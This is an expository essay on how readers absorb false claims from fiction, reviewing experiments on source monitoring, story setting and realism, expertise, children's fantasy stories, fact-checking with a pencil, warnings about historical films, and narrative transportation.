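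Source monitoring theory holds that memories don't reliably record where they came from. People work out the source, sometimes automatically from the sights, places and feelings that come back with the memory, and sometimes by deliberate reasoning ("I was in the armchair, so it must have been the novel"). They can get it wrong, so the obvious explanation for why a story's claim sticks is that readers think they learned it at school.

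Forgetting the source can't be the full explanation, because Marsh and colleagues' subjects knew they were using information from the stories. Remembering the source only helps people who think to check it, and a question about the largest ocean gives them no reason to ask where they learned the answer. Even if they do ask, remembering that it came from a story doesn't settle whether it is true.

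People can also credit a claim to both the story and their own earlier knowledge. Marsh and colleagues' subjects often said they had known the story's "facts" beforehand, and *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* reports something similar outside fiction. Participants were more likely to say they already knew repeated information than new information, and they came up with sources for this supposed knowledge. A reader who makes this mistake remembers that the claim about the Atlantic was in the story, but thinks the story reminded them of a fact they already knew. Knowing that the story is invented therefore doesn't make them doubt the claim.

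Gander and colleagues make a more basic argument that source monitoring cannot be the only thing that keeps fact and fiction apart, because most adults know that unicorns are fictional without being able to say where they learned it. They therefore propose three mechanisms.

In content-based reasoning, people judge a memory by what it contains. A person who remembers a flying broom can conclude that it came from fiction, because brooms don't fly. In source monitoring, the person traces the memory to its source, such as a Harry Potter book, which they know to be fiction. The remaining mechanism is an associative link, a direct connection in memory between an item and the concept of fiction. For example, a man who looked like Santa Claus could exist, and few people remember who told them that he doesn't, but the link stops adults from looking for him. Associative links also work for novels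 that mix real and invented things, because a reader can form a link for one part of a story and not for another.

| Mechanism | How it fails | When distraction should do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based reasoning | The invented content is realistic | While remembering |
| Automatic source monitoring | The person picks the wrong source | While reading |
| Deliberate source monitoring | The person picks the wrong source, or the source mixes fact and fiction | While reading or remembering |
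| Link to the concept of fiction | The link is weak or missing | While reading |

The ocean claim could get past all of these. It is realistic, and knowing its source doesn't show whether it is true. A reader would link it to fiction only if they thought the ranking of the oceans was invented, and Gander and colleagues suppose that people treat information as factual unless something indicates otherwise. This is close to Gilbert's view, except that a reader who recognises something as fictional can mark it as such from the start, without believing it first. The proposal explains a lot, perhaps because it has so many parts. Gander and colleagues present the entries in the table as hypotheses for others to test.

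### Is fiction a specially strong source?

All these accounts would also apply to an encyclopedia with mistakes in it. A story could mislead readers more than an encyclopedia does, because people absorbed in a plot may be less able to draw on what they know and so miss errors. It could also mislead them less, because they concentrate on how events and characters fit together and may pay little attention to a stray remark about an ocean.

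Fazio and colleagues tested these possibilities against each other in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (2015). They put the same kind of misleading references into a coherent story and into a list of sentences matched to the story in several ways. Participants found the story more engaging, but in two experiments they picked up more misinformation from the list.

Fazio and colleagues also had some participants fill in missing letters as they read, which forces attention onto individual words. Readers of the story absorbed more of its errors as a result, but the task had no effect on readers of the list. Memory explains both results more easily than Gilbert's account does. People already read a list one item at a time, so the letters changed little, whereas readers of a story would otherwise have skimmed over the details. On Gilbert's account, filling in the letters could have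 left readers of the story with no attention for disbelief, but it should then have affected readers of the list as well.

So fiction does not seem especially effective at making readers believe incidental claims, and absorption in the story may even protect readers by drawing their attention elsewhere. The result may not extend to claims that are central to the plot, because readers have to attend to those to follow the story. The experiment also removed an advantage that stories have outside the laboratory, where people choose to spend hours reading novels but not lists of sentences.

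### Telling the accounts apart

Distracting people as they read should distinguish Gilbert's account from the memory account. If readers believe a claim first and reject it later, distraction should produce more misinformation answers because it prevents the rejection. If the error depends on remembering the story's claim, distraction should produce fewer. Both effects could occur and cancel out, so an experimenter would also have to test what people remember of the story and analyze the remembered claims separately. For those claims, distraction is clearly predicted to increase errors only if Gilbert's account is right or if distraction weakens the claim's link to fiction.

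Distraction during the quiz should matter more if readers normally catch some errors at that point, by searching for a better answer or thinking about where the first one came from, than if they already believe the claim. Gander and colleagues predict that a distracting task at this stage would impair content-based reasoning without affecting the link to fiction.

Another test is whether people also believe what follows from the claim. *Illusory implications* (2025), which argues that incidental exposure to ideas can induce beliefs, distinguishes believing a claim from merely finding it easy to process. Ease of processing should mostly make the claim itself and similar sentences more convincing, while belief should also make its consequences more convincing. The false conclusions that readers drew in the experiments by Butler and colleagues count against ease as the only explanation, but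 readers may have drawn them just to follow the plot. A better test would be to ask readers, a week later, about a consequence that no one would think of while reading.

Knowledge neglect predicts that many errors should be easy to undo. The person who wrote "the Atlantic" should often switch if offered a choice between the Atlantic and the Pacific, whereas someone who had come to believe the story would have less reason to switch.

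Gander and colleagues suggest a test of source monitoring, the idea that people keep fiction separate from fact by remembering where they learned it. Researchers would teach people new facts and new fictions from several sources, then test separately whether they remember each item's source and whether it was fictional. If the idea is right, people who forget an item's source should also forget whether it was invented. Gander and colleagues predict that the two kinds of memory will be unrelated.

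## Which claims leave the story and which stay inside it?

Readers of the ocean story don't believe that its hero exists, but many believe what he said about the Atlantic. To find out why they believe one claim and not the other, researchers have varied the claim, the story around it and the person reading.

### Plot details and claims about the world

Gerrig and Prentice made an early attempt to answer this question in *The Representation of Fictional Information*. In their story, "The Kidnapping", a student called Brad seems to have been taken prisoner by a radical political group, but his parents, his friends and an actor staged the kidnapping, according to Appel and Richter (2007) in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*.

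The story contained two kinds of information that could match the real world or depart from it. Context-specific claims, which Gerrig and Prentice called context details, described the setting of Brad's adventure. Context-general claims were general statements that the characters exchanged in conversation, such as that most forms of mental illness are (or are not) contagious, or that brushing is (or is not) good for the teeth and gums.

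Afterwards, readers judged whether statements were true in the real world, and the experimenters timed their answers. Readers took longer to judge a context-general statement if the story had contained the false version of it. Context details caused no comparable delay.

If readers of Brad's story are slower to reject its false statement about mental illness than people who haven't read it, the delay suggests that the story's claim came to mind and that they had to overcome it. The claim must then be in a part of memory that people draw on to answer ordinary questions about the world. If readers had kept the story entirely separate from the rest of their knowledge, a question about real mental illness would bring to mind only what they knew about real illness, and they would reject the false statement as quickly as people who hadn't read the story.

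A less interesting explanation is that readers who recognise a sentence from the story may pause because they are unsure whether the experimenter wants the answer for Brad's world or the real one. The pause would then reflect only good memory and an unclear instruction. But the same pause should occur with context details, where the two worlds most obviously differ, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

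Potts and Peterson (1985) and Potts, St. John and Kirson (1989) had developed a more direct way to measure whether people store new information apart or merge it with what they know. They reasoned that information stored apart should be easier to retrieve just after people have retrieved something else stored with it. So they taught people new information and then tested it both among other items from the same text and among unrelated items.

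To use invented numbers, a person might verify a fact about an unfamiliar bird in 1.2 seconds when the neighbouring questions come from the same text and in 1.7 seconds when they don't. That half-second gap would indicate that the person stored the fact separately from their general knowledge of birds. If they had merged the two, they could recall the fact just as easily without a reminder of the text, and the gap would be close to zero. In the 1989 experiments, the gap was larger for people who thought the information was made up than for people who thought it was real.

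A fictional label therefore encourages people to store information separately, which is compatible with the delay that Gerrig and Prentice found. Potts's method measures how much a reader depends on reminders of the story to retrieve a claim, while the delay measures whether the claim interferes when the reader consults their knowledge of the world. A claim can depend on reminders and still interfere, which is what Gerrig and Prentice meant by a hybrid representation. The participants with dementia in Marsh and colleagues' study, who used the stories most when something reminded them to, may have been an extreme case of this dependence.

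Readers probably don't keep fact and fiction apart by how their memories feel. Gander and colleagues review experiments in which people read similar stories labeled as either fact or fiction. The label did not affect readers' mental imagery in one experiment, or the clarity and visual detail of their memories in another.

### Stories set at home and away

A story's setting might also affect how critically people read it. *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts* (Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis, 1997) tested this with 29 students at Yale and 30 at Princeton. Each student read a story set at their own university, one set at the other university, or an unrelated control story. In the campus stories, characters made weak and unsupported claims on 16 topics, for example that aerobic exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The students then used a 9-point scale to rate how much they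 agreed with statements on these topics.

Prentice and colleagues expected students to think hard enough to reject the claims only if they were familiar with the setting. As predicted, students' beliefs moved towards the story's claims only when it was set at another university.

On Prentice and colleagues' account, a familiar setting prompts readers to check what they read, and a student who has started to check a story's campus geography goes on to check its medical claims. The opposite prediction would have been just as reasonable, because accurate details about buildings the student walks past every day could make the rest of the story seem accurate too.

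However, the groups were very small. Only about ten students at each university read any one story, or about twenty across both. Suppose that both campus stories shifted beliefs by half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. A standard test comparing twenty readers with twenty controls would detect a shift of that size only about one time in three. One campus story could easily pass the test and the other fail it, even if they were equally persuasive.

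To show that the setting matters, researchers have to compare the two campus stories with each other. With twenty readers for each, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is larger than the effect in this example. Collecting 16 ratings from each student makes that student's average more precise but doesn't increase the number of students. Studies with small groups also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because only a large observed difference can reach significance.

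In *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (1999), Wheeler, Green and Brock reported three exact replications of the experiment. Readers consistently became more accepting of the characters' claims, including blatantly false ones, but the replications did not reproduce the effect of setting.

Wheeler and colleagues also tested whether a familiar campus protects readers by making them think. If it does, people who think hard anyway should resist the story wherever it is set. The researchers measured how closely students had scrutinised the stories and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait called "need for cognition". According to Appel and Richter's summary of this research, stories persuaded people whether they were high or low in need for cognition. A later study by Green found that stories persuaded people whether or not they had experience of the topic.

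The belief change in these four experiments is much better established than the exception for stories set where readers live, which may well have been chance. A familiar setting may still give a little protection, or give it at some universities and not others, but the evidence is too weak to count on it.

Readers can also come to agree more with a claim without accepting it. If average agreement that exercise weakens the heart rises from 2 to 3.5 on a 9-point scale (again with invented numbers), readers still disagree with the claim on average. The average can rise because everyone became slightly less sure that the claim is false or because a few people changed their minds completely.

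### Realistic and fantastic stories

Many realistic novels are set in a world close to the actual one. *The Great Gatsby* mentions Biloxi, Tennessee, though Biloxi is in Mississippi. Little else in the novel gives readers reason to doubt its American geography, so a reader who doesn't know Biloxi may well believe it is in Tennessee. In a story with wizards, the same reader knows that the author has changed some things about the world and might wonder whether the geography has changed too.

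In *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) ran two experiments to test whether a story's realism affects how much of its misinformation readers later use. Participants read realistic or unrealistic stories containing correct, false or neutral information, then took a general-knowledge test. Those who had read unrealistic stories used less of the misinformation. The effect seems to have been modest. Braasch, Blair and Kreuz, who study how readers pick up errors when absorbed in a story, describe a less plausible setting as only "mildly effective".

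This seems to be only partly good judgement. A fantastic world is a worse guide to the real one, but the evidence suggests that readers also lose some of the true facts in a fantasy, which a reader with good judgement would still learn. For an undergraduate thesis, *Witches, Warlocks, and...Fulgurites?* (2014), Vaisarova had 259 American adults read either a realistic or a fantasy story containing obscure facts. (A fulgurite is a tube of glass that forms when lightning strikes sand.) On a test that followed and seemed unrelated, those who had read the fantasy were less likely to use facts from the story.

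The two results suggest that readers are more skeptical of everything in a fantastic story, whether true or false. This skepticism reduces the number of errors they pick up but doesn't make them better at telling errors from facts. If it reduces their belief in true and false claims by the same fraction, they learn less from the story, and the proportion of errors in what they learn stays the same.

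It isn't clear how the discount works. Vaisarova found that trust in the genre's accuracy did not explain why readers used fewer facts from fantasy. Participants' confidence in answers they attributed only to the story suggested that they made some judgement about genre after an answer had come to mind. That can't be the whole process, though, and attention may be part of it. A reader working out how a story's magic operates has less attention to spare for a remark about glass.

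### Errors too absurd to pass

Hinze and colleagues (2014), in *Pilgrims Sailing the Titanic*, kept the stories realistic and varied how absurd the errors were. A story might name the Pilgrims' ship as the *Mayflower* (correct), the *Godspeed* (a plausible error) or the *Titanic* (an absurd one). The *Godspeed* is plausible because it also carried English colonists to America, though to Virginia and thirteen years earlier. On a later knowledge test, participants used the absurd errors much less than the plausible ones, and they still used the accurate statements.

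In a further experiment, participants said what they were thinking as they read. They expressed more scepticism about absurd errors than plausible ones, which they often didn't comment on and some openly accepted. This fits the validation account, in which readers notice a false claim when it clashes with what the sentence brings to mind. Readers associate "Titanic" with an iceberg and the twentieth century, which have nothing to do with the Pilgrims, but most people have no associations with "Godspeed".

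Here readers do sort claims, rejecting the bad ones and keeping the good ones from the same story. Unfortunately, they are best at catching the errors that would do the least harm. Few people would believe for long that the Pilgrims sailed on the *Titanic*, even if they accepted it for an afternoon, but a reader could believe a plausible error for years without anyone correcting it.

A claim's plausibility may also determine whether its source matters. Foy, LoCasto and colleagues (2016), in *Would a madman have been so wise as this?*, argue that readers accept highly plausible claims from almost anyone, and that a credible source mainly helps claims that seem less likely. If they are right, an unreliable narrator such as the forgetful Wanda protects readers least from plausible falsehoods, which they are most likely to believe.

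The claim that aerobic exercise is bad for the heart seems at first to contradict this, because it changed beliefs in the campus stories even though most people know that exercise is good for the heart. This is probably partly because those beliefs were measured with ratings, which can register a slight loss of certainty, whereas a quiz answer changes only when someone picks the wrong name. People can also easily think of something that supports the exercise claim, such as a runner who collapsed, but would struggle to do the same for the *Titanic* claim. A claim that most people know is false may therefore not seem absurd if they can think of something in its favour.

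### What experts catch

Fazio and colleagues found that prior knowledge gave no protection, but they tested ordinary general knowledge, such as which ocean is the largest. A person may have learned that at school and hardly thought about it since. Perhaps knowledge protects people only when they use it every day.

In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked graduate students in biology and history to answer questions in both subjects while watching for errors. Some questions contained a false assumption, such as one about the US state where the forty-niners were searching for oil. (They were searching for gold, in California.) Students missed fewer errors in their own subject than in the other, and were less likely to repeat those errors later.

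The students still missed some errors even when the experimenters printed them in bold and underlined them. They are unlikely to have skipped over a word in bold type, so they must have read "oil" without comparing it with what they knew. Cantor and Marsh conclude that people, including experts, often judge truth by shortcuts that usually work instead of checking each fact against memory.

Expertise could protect novel readers either more or less than it protected these students. The students were answering questions, with no plot to follow, and they knew there were errors to find. A historian reading a thriller has neither advantage, so the experiment could overstate the protection. But people answering a question tend to look for the answer and take the rest of the sentence for granted, so a historian may be quicker to object when a character simply states something wrong.

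The finding also doesn't overturn the one by Fazio and colleagues, who compared facts that a person did or did not know. Cantor and Marsh compared fields in which a person was or was not an expert. An expert knows the fact about the forty-niners and dozens of related facts about mining camps, banks and the price of gold, any of which might come to mind and clash with "oil". Someone who knows only that the Pacific is the largest ocean has just that one fact to help them notice a mistake about it.

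### Children and the fantasy story

Separating fact from invention in stories is harder for young children than for any of these readers, because they spend much of their time with invented stories and know too little about the world to judge most claims by their content. But they do get early practice with pretence. Gander and colleagues note that children begin to pretend at around 12 months and that their pretence becomes more complex between about three and five years.

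In *Preschoolers' Quarantining of Fantasy Stories*, Richert and Smith (2011) had children aged three and a half to five and a half listen to stories in which a character solved a problem, then gave the children a similar problem. Across two studies, the children were less likely to use the character's solution if the story was about fantasy characters than if it was about real ones. The word "quarantining" suggests that children keep information from a fantasy separate until it proves safe.

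*The Youngest Readers' Dilemma*, a 2017 review by Hopkins and Weisberg, discusses the wider problem that fiction can teach children about the world but also contains things they should not learn, and seldom marks which are which. Children do learn words, facts and solutions from stories, and they often carry over more when the story resembles the world they live in.

At least three things could explain Richert and Smith's result, and only the first would mean the children were sorting claims rather than failing to learn. They might have remembered the fantasy story's solution and seen that their own problem was similar, but held back because they doubted that things work the same way in the real world. They might have remembered the solution without seeing that it applied, because a problem in an enchanted setting doesn't look much like one in a playroom. Or the fantasy might have distracted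 them so that they never took in the solution.

Fantasy doesn't generally stop children from taking in new information. In *Shovels and Swords*, Weisberg and colleagues (2015) taught 154 preschoolers new words using stories and toys with either realistic themes, such as farms, or fantastical ones, such as dragons. Both groups understood the new words about equally well, but the fantasy group improved more at producing them. It may matter that a word means the same thing in a fantasy world, while a solution to a practical problem depends on how the world works.

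That difference suggests some real selectivity, but it comes from comparing separate studies with different tasks, and the children may instead have failed to see the resemblance. Caution also has a drawback, because the solutions in Richert and Smith's stories would have worked in real life, and a child who sorted perfectly would have used them. The children seem to have judged by the general character of the story more than by the particular solution, much as the adults in Vaisarova's study did with obscure facts. This is a sensible approach for a four-year-old who can't yet tell which parts of a fantasy depend on magic.

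When children don't use a story character's solution on a similar real problem, a researcher could find out why by asking them what the character did and then hinting that the story might help. A child who can't remember the solution never learned it, and one who uses it after the hint had probably missed the resemblance between the two problems. A child who remembers the solution and understands the hint, but still says "that only works for wizards", has decided that the solution doesn't apply outside the story.

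### A rough ranking

The table below ranks kinds of claim by how readily people take them from stories into real-world belief, starting with the most readily taken. The ranking is approximate because it combines results from quizzes, ratings, response times and practical problems. Whether people are right to take these claims from a story depends on the rules for export that philosophers have proposed.

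| Kind of claim | How readily it leaves the story | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible context-general claim in a realistic story (the Atlantic is the largest ocean) | Readily, even when the reader knows better | Strong: many quiz experiments, some with a test before reading |
| Context-general claim that most people know to be false but can imagine reasons for (exercise weakens the heart) | Fairly readily, though often as a partial loss of certainty | Strong that it happens, after several replications; weak on how much |
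| Context-general claim in a fantastic story | Somewhat less readily, and true facts suffer too | Moderate: two experiments by Horton and colleagues and one thesis |
| Solution to a practical problem in a fantasy story, for young children | Less readily than from a realistic story | Moderate on the difference; weak on the reason for it |
| Error in the reader's own field of expertise | Less readily, but not never | Indirect: Cantor and Marsh used questions, not stories |
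| Absurd context-general claim (the Pilgrims sailed on the *Titanic*) | Seldom | Moderate: two experiments with consistent results |
| Context-specific detail of the plot or setting | Hardly at all | Thin: mainly response times for one story, though everyday experience agrees |

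## What protects readers from a story's errors?

Readers reject absurd errors without help, but they accept many plausible ones. Researchers have tried to make readers more careful, but several of the obvious methods had no effect, and two led readers to accept more errors.

### Warnings, extra time and red type

The warning in *Learning errors from fiction* made no difference to students' answers, even though warnings help eyewitnesses resist false details in later accounts of what they saw and reduce false memories in experiments with word lists. Perhaps following the plot left the students too little attention to act on the warning. In the next experiment, all the students were warned, and they read stories written at either a sixth-grade level (for children of about eleven) or a twelfth-grade level. Students who read the easier stories should have had plenty of attention left for spotting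 mistakes, but they learned no fewer errors.

In 2008, experimenters slowed the stories down because extra time helps people avoid false memories in other tasks. But readers with more time repeated more of the stories' errors on the quiz.

Eslick and colleagues tested whether readers would check a story's facts if they knew which phrases to check. They printed some of the factual phrases in red, so readers only had to judge whether those were right, not find them first. Readers became more likely to repeat an error if it was in red, even when it contradicted a well-known fact.

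These failures make more sense given that remembering a story well also means remembering its errors. Extra time and red type help people remember what they read. They could also help people check it, but Eslick and colleagues conclude that readers mostly don't use them for that. In a word-list experiment, by contrast, the typical false memory is of a word that was never on the list, so a better memory of the list protects people.

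### Reading with a pencil

Readers are better protected from a story's errors when they have to judge the text as they read. In the last experiment in *Learning errors from fiction*, students pressed a key each time they noticed an error, and they later repeated fewer of the story's errors, though still some. Dreyer (2013), summarising the work for the website OnFiction, adds that readers repeated only about 5 per cent of the errors they had acknowledged while reading.

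In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) asked readers to correct the errors as well as notice them. They used the story "The Kidnapping", with eight true claims and eight false ones on topics such as seat belts and toothbrushing, and set it at Carleton College so that their Northwestern University students wouldn't know the setting. A separate group, asked to choose between the true and false versions of each claim, chose the true one 92 per cent of the time.

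Twenty-eight students simply read the story, did puzzles for seven and a half minutes, and then judged statements on the same topics as true or false "in everyday life". They were wrong 29.4 per cent of the time after reading false claims and 14.5 per cent after reading true ones. Another 28 students read an unrelated detective story and were also wrong 14.5 per cent of the time. The false claims therefore doubled the error rate, while the true ones had no measurable effect, probably because most students already knew them.

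A third group of 28 students read "The Kidnapping" with a pencil and instructions to correct any facts they thought were wrong. They made about 17 edits each, many to spelling, grammar or style, and caught just over four of the eight false claims on average. Their error rates were 18.5 per cent after false claims and 14.1 per cent after true ones, so the gap shrank from 14.9 points to 4.4.

The statistical evidence for this apparently large improvement is weak. The gap was significant only among the ordinary readers but, as with the campus stories, that doesn't show that the two groups differed. When Rapp and colleagues compared the groups directly, the difference was significant if they treated the claims as the random sample, but not if they treated the students as the sample or allowed for both. Their figures imply a 95 per cent margin of error of at least 14 points on an improvement of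 10.4 points.

They then ran a better test, randomly assigning 96 students to read the story normally, correct it, or highlight doubtful facts without changing them. They also removed the characters' arguments for the claims, because students might have been agreeing with those arguments more than with the claims themselves. In the original story, for instance, a character who doubted the value of seat belts could point out that a belt might trap someone in a car.

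The table shows the percentage of wrong judgements in both experiments with "The Kidnapping" and in this later one.

| Group | After false claims | After true claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story, reading only (28 students) | 29.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Original story, correcting (28) | 18.5 | 14.1 | 4.4 |
| Story without the arguments, reading only (32) | 19.5 | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| Story without the arguments, correcting (32) | 8.6 | 10.2 | −1.6 |
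| Story without the arguments, highlighting (32) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

This time the direct comparison was significant when Rapp and colleagues treated the students as the sample and when they allowed for both students and claims, but it narrowly missed significance when they treated the claims alone as the sample. Students who read eight false claims in the ordinary way later misjudged an average of about one and a half of those topics, compared with one for students with a highlighter and about two thirds of one for students with a pencil. Correcting took 24 minutes and ordinary reading just under 20, but the benefit remained after Rapp and colleagues adjusted for time.

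Students were misled much less often by errors they caught than by errors they missed. In the earlier fact-checking experiment, they misjudged 10.7 per cent of the statements about false claims they had edited and 26.4 per cent of the statements about false claims they had left alone. In the later experiment, the figures were 4.0 and 26.8 per cent when students used a pencil, and 2.4 and 22.6 per cent when they used a highlighter.

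Prior knowledge probably explains some of the difference in these figures between caught and missed errors, because students mostly correct claims they already know to be wrong. Someone who knows all about seat belts will correct the false claim and answer the later question correctly, and might have done so without editing the story. But editing helped as well, because in the randomised experiment fact-checking cut the total number of errors after false claims by more than half, which prior knowledge alone would not have done.

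Students who had looked for errors were misled by the ones they missed about as often as students who had read the story normally. This is also evidence against the idea that the instructions simply made students suspicious, since suspicious readers should resist false claims in general, including ones they don't mark.

Using a highlighter helped students, while Eslick and colleagues' red type did harm, even though both put the important phrase in a bright colour. The difference is that a student who highlights a claim has already decided that it looks wrong, but one who reads a phrase printed in red may remember it without ever making that judgement.

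Salovich (2022), in *Evaluative Mindsets and the Influence of False Information*, describes how such a decision could help memory. In her example, a story uses "narcolepsy" to mean being unable to sleep. A reader who carries on stores a new link between narcolepsy and sleeplessness, which can later compete with the right word. If the reader instead stops and thinks "no, that's insomnia", they retrieve the right word and store it along with the wrong one. On the quiz, remembering the error is then likely to bring back the correction too.

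In Salovich's own experiments, people who deliberately judged whether claims were accurate later repeated fewer false ones and used more of their correct knowledge. But this requires some relevant knowledge. In work by Brashier and colleagues that Salovich cites, focusing on accuracy removed the illusory truth effect only for statements that were well known to be false.

### Help before the story and after it

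Readers may need the right answer fresh in mind to resist a story's errors. Mullet, Umanath and Marsh (2014), in *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, had participants study general-knowledge questions with their answers either a few minutes or a week before reading stories that contained misleading references. Studying the answers just before the stories protected participants from the errors on a later test.

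Other participants had to retrieve the answers from memory instead. This gave them no protection, even when they did it only minutes before the stories, although recalling something usually strengthens memory more than rereading it does. Mullet and colleagues suggest that retrieving a fact may help people take in related misinformation. A reader who has just been thinking about the largest ocean may pay closer attention when a character mentions it, and so remember the wrong answer better. A simpler explanation is that people who recall "the Pacific" themselves get no confirmation that it is correct, as they would from an answer sheet, so they may well defer to the story when it contradicts them.

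The result fits with Fazio and colleagues' finding that people who had answered a question correctly two weeks earlier could still be misled. Retrieving knowledge was thought to help in the fact-checking experiments, but readers there retrieved it while correcting the story. A reader who corrects "the Atlantic" to "the Pacific" has to compare the two answers, while someone who recalls "the Pacific" before the story begins may never do so.

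Another approach is to teach readers that false information can influence them. Its advantage is that nobody needs to know in advance which errors the story contains. Salovich tested whether people would start evaluating claims unprompted after seeing evidence that false information had influenced them.

Research on retracted news gives some idea of how much such self-knowledge helps. In a typical experiment, people read that gas cylinders caused a warehouse fire and then that the cylinders were empty. Many still mention gas when asked about the fire. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* reports that explaining this tendency to people in detail made them rely less on the retracted information, but did not stop them altogether. Also giving them another plausible explanation for the event reduced their reliance further, but still did not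 eliminate it. Readers of fiction are worse off in one respect, because stories seldom include corrections of their own errors.

Looking things up after the story can also help readers. Most experiments forbid this, unlike ordinary life, where a person who is asked about the largest ocean usually has a phone within reach. In *You Could Look it up*, Donovan (2020) let participants search online while answering questions about what they had read. This reliably reduced their use of false information in a general adult sample, and again in a second experiment with a different sample.

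Searching has a large advantage over fact-checking with a pencil because it works for facts the reader never knew, but people have to think of doing it. Donovan devoted a further experiment to getting participants to search more often, so the opportunity to search evidently wasn't enough by itself.

### Films in history lessons

Protecting students from a story's errors matters to teachers who show feature films in history lessons, because the films can make students care about a period but also get things wrong. *Glory*, about a regiment in the American Civil War, depicts most of the new recruits as former slaves from the South, although most were free men from the North. *U-571* has Americans planning to seize an Enigma coding machine from a German submarine, although it was the British navy that captured enough Enigma material to break the German naval code.

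Butler, Zaromb and colleagues (2009), in *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, showed students film clips and had them study accurate texts on the same topics. Some of the information in the clips agreed with the texts and some contradicted them. A week later, the students took a test on what the texts had said. Education Week (2009) reports that there were 54 participants, all psychology undergraduates.

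According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn*, a press release about the study, students who saw a clip that agreed with the text recalled about 50 per cent more of the relevant information than students who had only read the text. When the clip contradicted the text, they gave the film's version as often as 50 per cent of the time. (The matching figures are a coincidence. One is a proportional improvement and the other is the highest rate of error.)

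These errors differ from the ones in the ocean experiments. The students had studied the right answer as part of the experiment and were tested on what the text had said, so a student who gave the film's version was wrong about the text as well as about history. The Psychologist reports that they attributed false information from the film to the text. Confusion about sources seems to have played a real part here, though it doesn't explain much of what happens with the short stories.

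Before each clip, students received a general warning, a specific one or none. Those who were told only that popular films can be inaccurate still repeated the films' errors. The specific warning identified the mistake, as in Education Week's example: "the film presented it this way but it really happened like this". This warning substantially reduced the errors, according to the paper's abstract. Butler went further in the press release, saying that it "completely negated" the effect. Teachers would be safer relying on the abstract's more cautious description.

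Scientific American's *We're Only Human* attributes this success to the warned students marking the film's version as false in memory. But such a warning also repeats the right answer, which could help by itself. Higham and colleagues (2017) partly separated these two explanations in a study of eyewitness-style memory. They warned people who had already encountered false information about an event, and told some of them exactly which test questions it affected. This specific warning removed the effect of the false information, while a general warning that some information had been false did not. People who already have the right answer in memory may therefore only need to know which question to be careful about, but that wouldn't help someone who never learned the answer.

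Some teachers prefer to let students find the mistakes themselves, as an exercise in critical thinking. Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012), in *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, tested this by pairing texts with similar film clips, each of which contradicted its text on one point. Students told to watch for inaccuracies took in as much misinformation as students who weren't, and some repeated errors they had themselves spotted. Students repeated substantially fewer errors only when they received feedback about the inaccuracies.

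It's not clear why looking for errors helped Rapp and colleagues' readers but not these students, but the readers probably had a much easier task. They already knew most of the facts about seat belts and toothbrushing, and they could stop at a sentence for as long as they liked. The students had to check a film as it played against a text they had only recently studied. With so little knowledge to rely on, a student may suspect that something is wrong without being sure what is true, and a week later could easily recall the film's vivid version instead. A reader who meets a plausible error in a novel about an unfamiliar period is in much the same position.

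### Reading for pleasure

The methods that work all correct a particular claim or at least mark it as wrong. Readers who fact-check a story supply the correction from their own knowledge, while specific warnings, feedback, answer sheets and search engines supply it from outside. General warnings leave readers to find the errors and judge them. Red type draws attention to a claim but still leaves readers to judge whether it is wrong, and they evidently skip that step.

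Hardly anyone will read a novel the way Rapp and colleagues' fact-checkers read "The Kidnapping". Checking the final version of that story, which had about 5,600 words, added four and a half minutes. At the same rate, checking a 100,000-word novel would add about an hour and twenty minutes. Many readers could spare the time, but stopping again and again to ask whether the novel's remarks about dentistry were true would defeat much of the purpose of reading it. *Learning errors from fiction* concludes that readers don't seem to check fiction of their own accord, but can if something reminds them each time.

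Readers are more likely to accept help that comes at the end of a story. Many historical novels have an author's note that explains which events are invented and where the author has changed dates or merged real people into one character. Such a note is in effect a specific warning that doesn't interrupt the story. Higham and colleagues' results give some reason to think that a warning can work after the false information as well as before it, although their participants were remembering an event, not a novel. But the note can only cover changes the author knows about, so it won't correct an author's mistaken belief that the Atlantic is the largest ocean.

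Many people also look up the true story after watching a film, and Donovan's results suggest this is worth doing. But they tend to look up what made them curious, such as whether the heroine existed or how the battle ended. They have no reason to look up the remark about the ocean, because it didn't seem doubtful.

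## Does fiction change attitudes as well as factual answers?

Fiction can also affect opinions that no reference book can settle, such as whether psychiatric patients should be free to leave hospital unsupervised, or how much a person owes a friend. Research on narrative persuasion is mostly about opinions like these. Often the story never states them, so readers can't copy them from the text.

### Absorption in a story

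Many of these studies build on the idea of transportation, which *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) developed from Gerrig's work. Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it and comes back slightly changed. Green and Brock define transportation as absorption in a story, with attention, imagery and feeling all focused on its events. An absorbed reader may not notice someone entering the room. They may also overlook real-world facts that contradict the story, which matters more for belief.

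Green and Brock's questionnaire has 15 statements, each rated from 1 to 7, so scores run from 15 to 105. Readers say, for example, whether they could picture the events, whether their mind wandered and whether the story affected them emotionally. Four of the statements ask how vividly they imagined particular characters or things. Scores depend partly on the story. When Green and Brock rewrote a murder story so that the victim, instead of being killed, got a fit of giggles from a clown blowing bubbles, the average fell from 73.9 to 62.3.

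Green and Brock used the murder story in their first three experiments. It came from a non-fiction bestseller about how people die. A girl called Katie goes to a shopping mall with her older sister, and a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. Readers might well conclude that such patients should be locked up or that the world is unjust, though neither claim appears in the story. Green and Brock divided readers at the middle transportation score and compared the two halves' beliefs. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, calculated from their averages. A positive number means that the more absorbed readers agreed more with what the story implied.

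| Belief | Experiment 1 (97 students) | Experiment 2 (69) | Experiment 3 (274) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence is common | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Psychiatric patients need restrictions | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| The world is unjust | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Crime doesn't pay | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

Taken individually, several of these differences could be due to chance, and the largest comes from the smallest experiment. But all twelve are positive, and the difference in each row was statistically significant when Green and Brock combined the three experiments.

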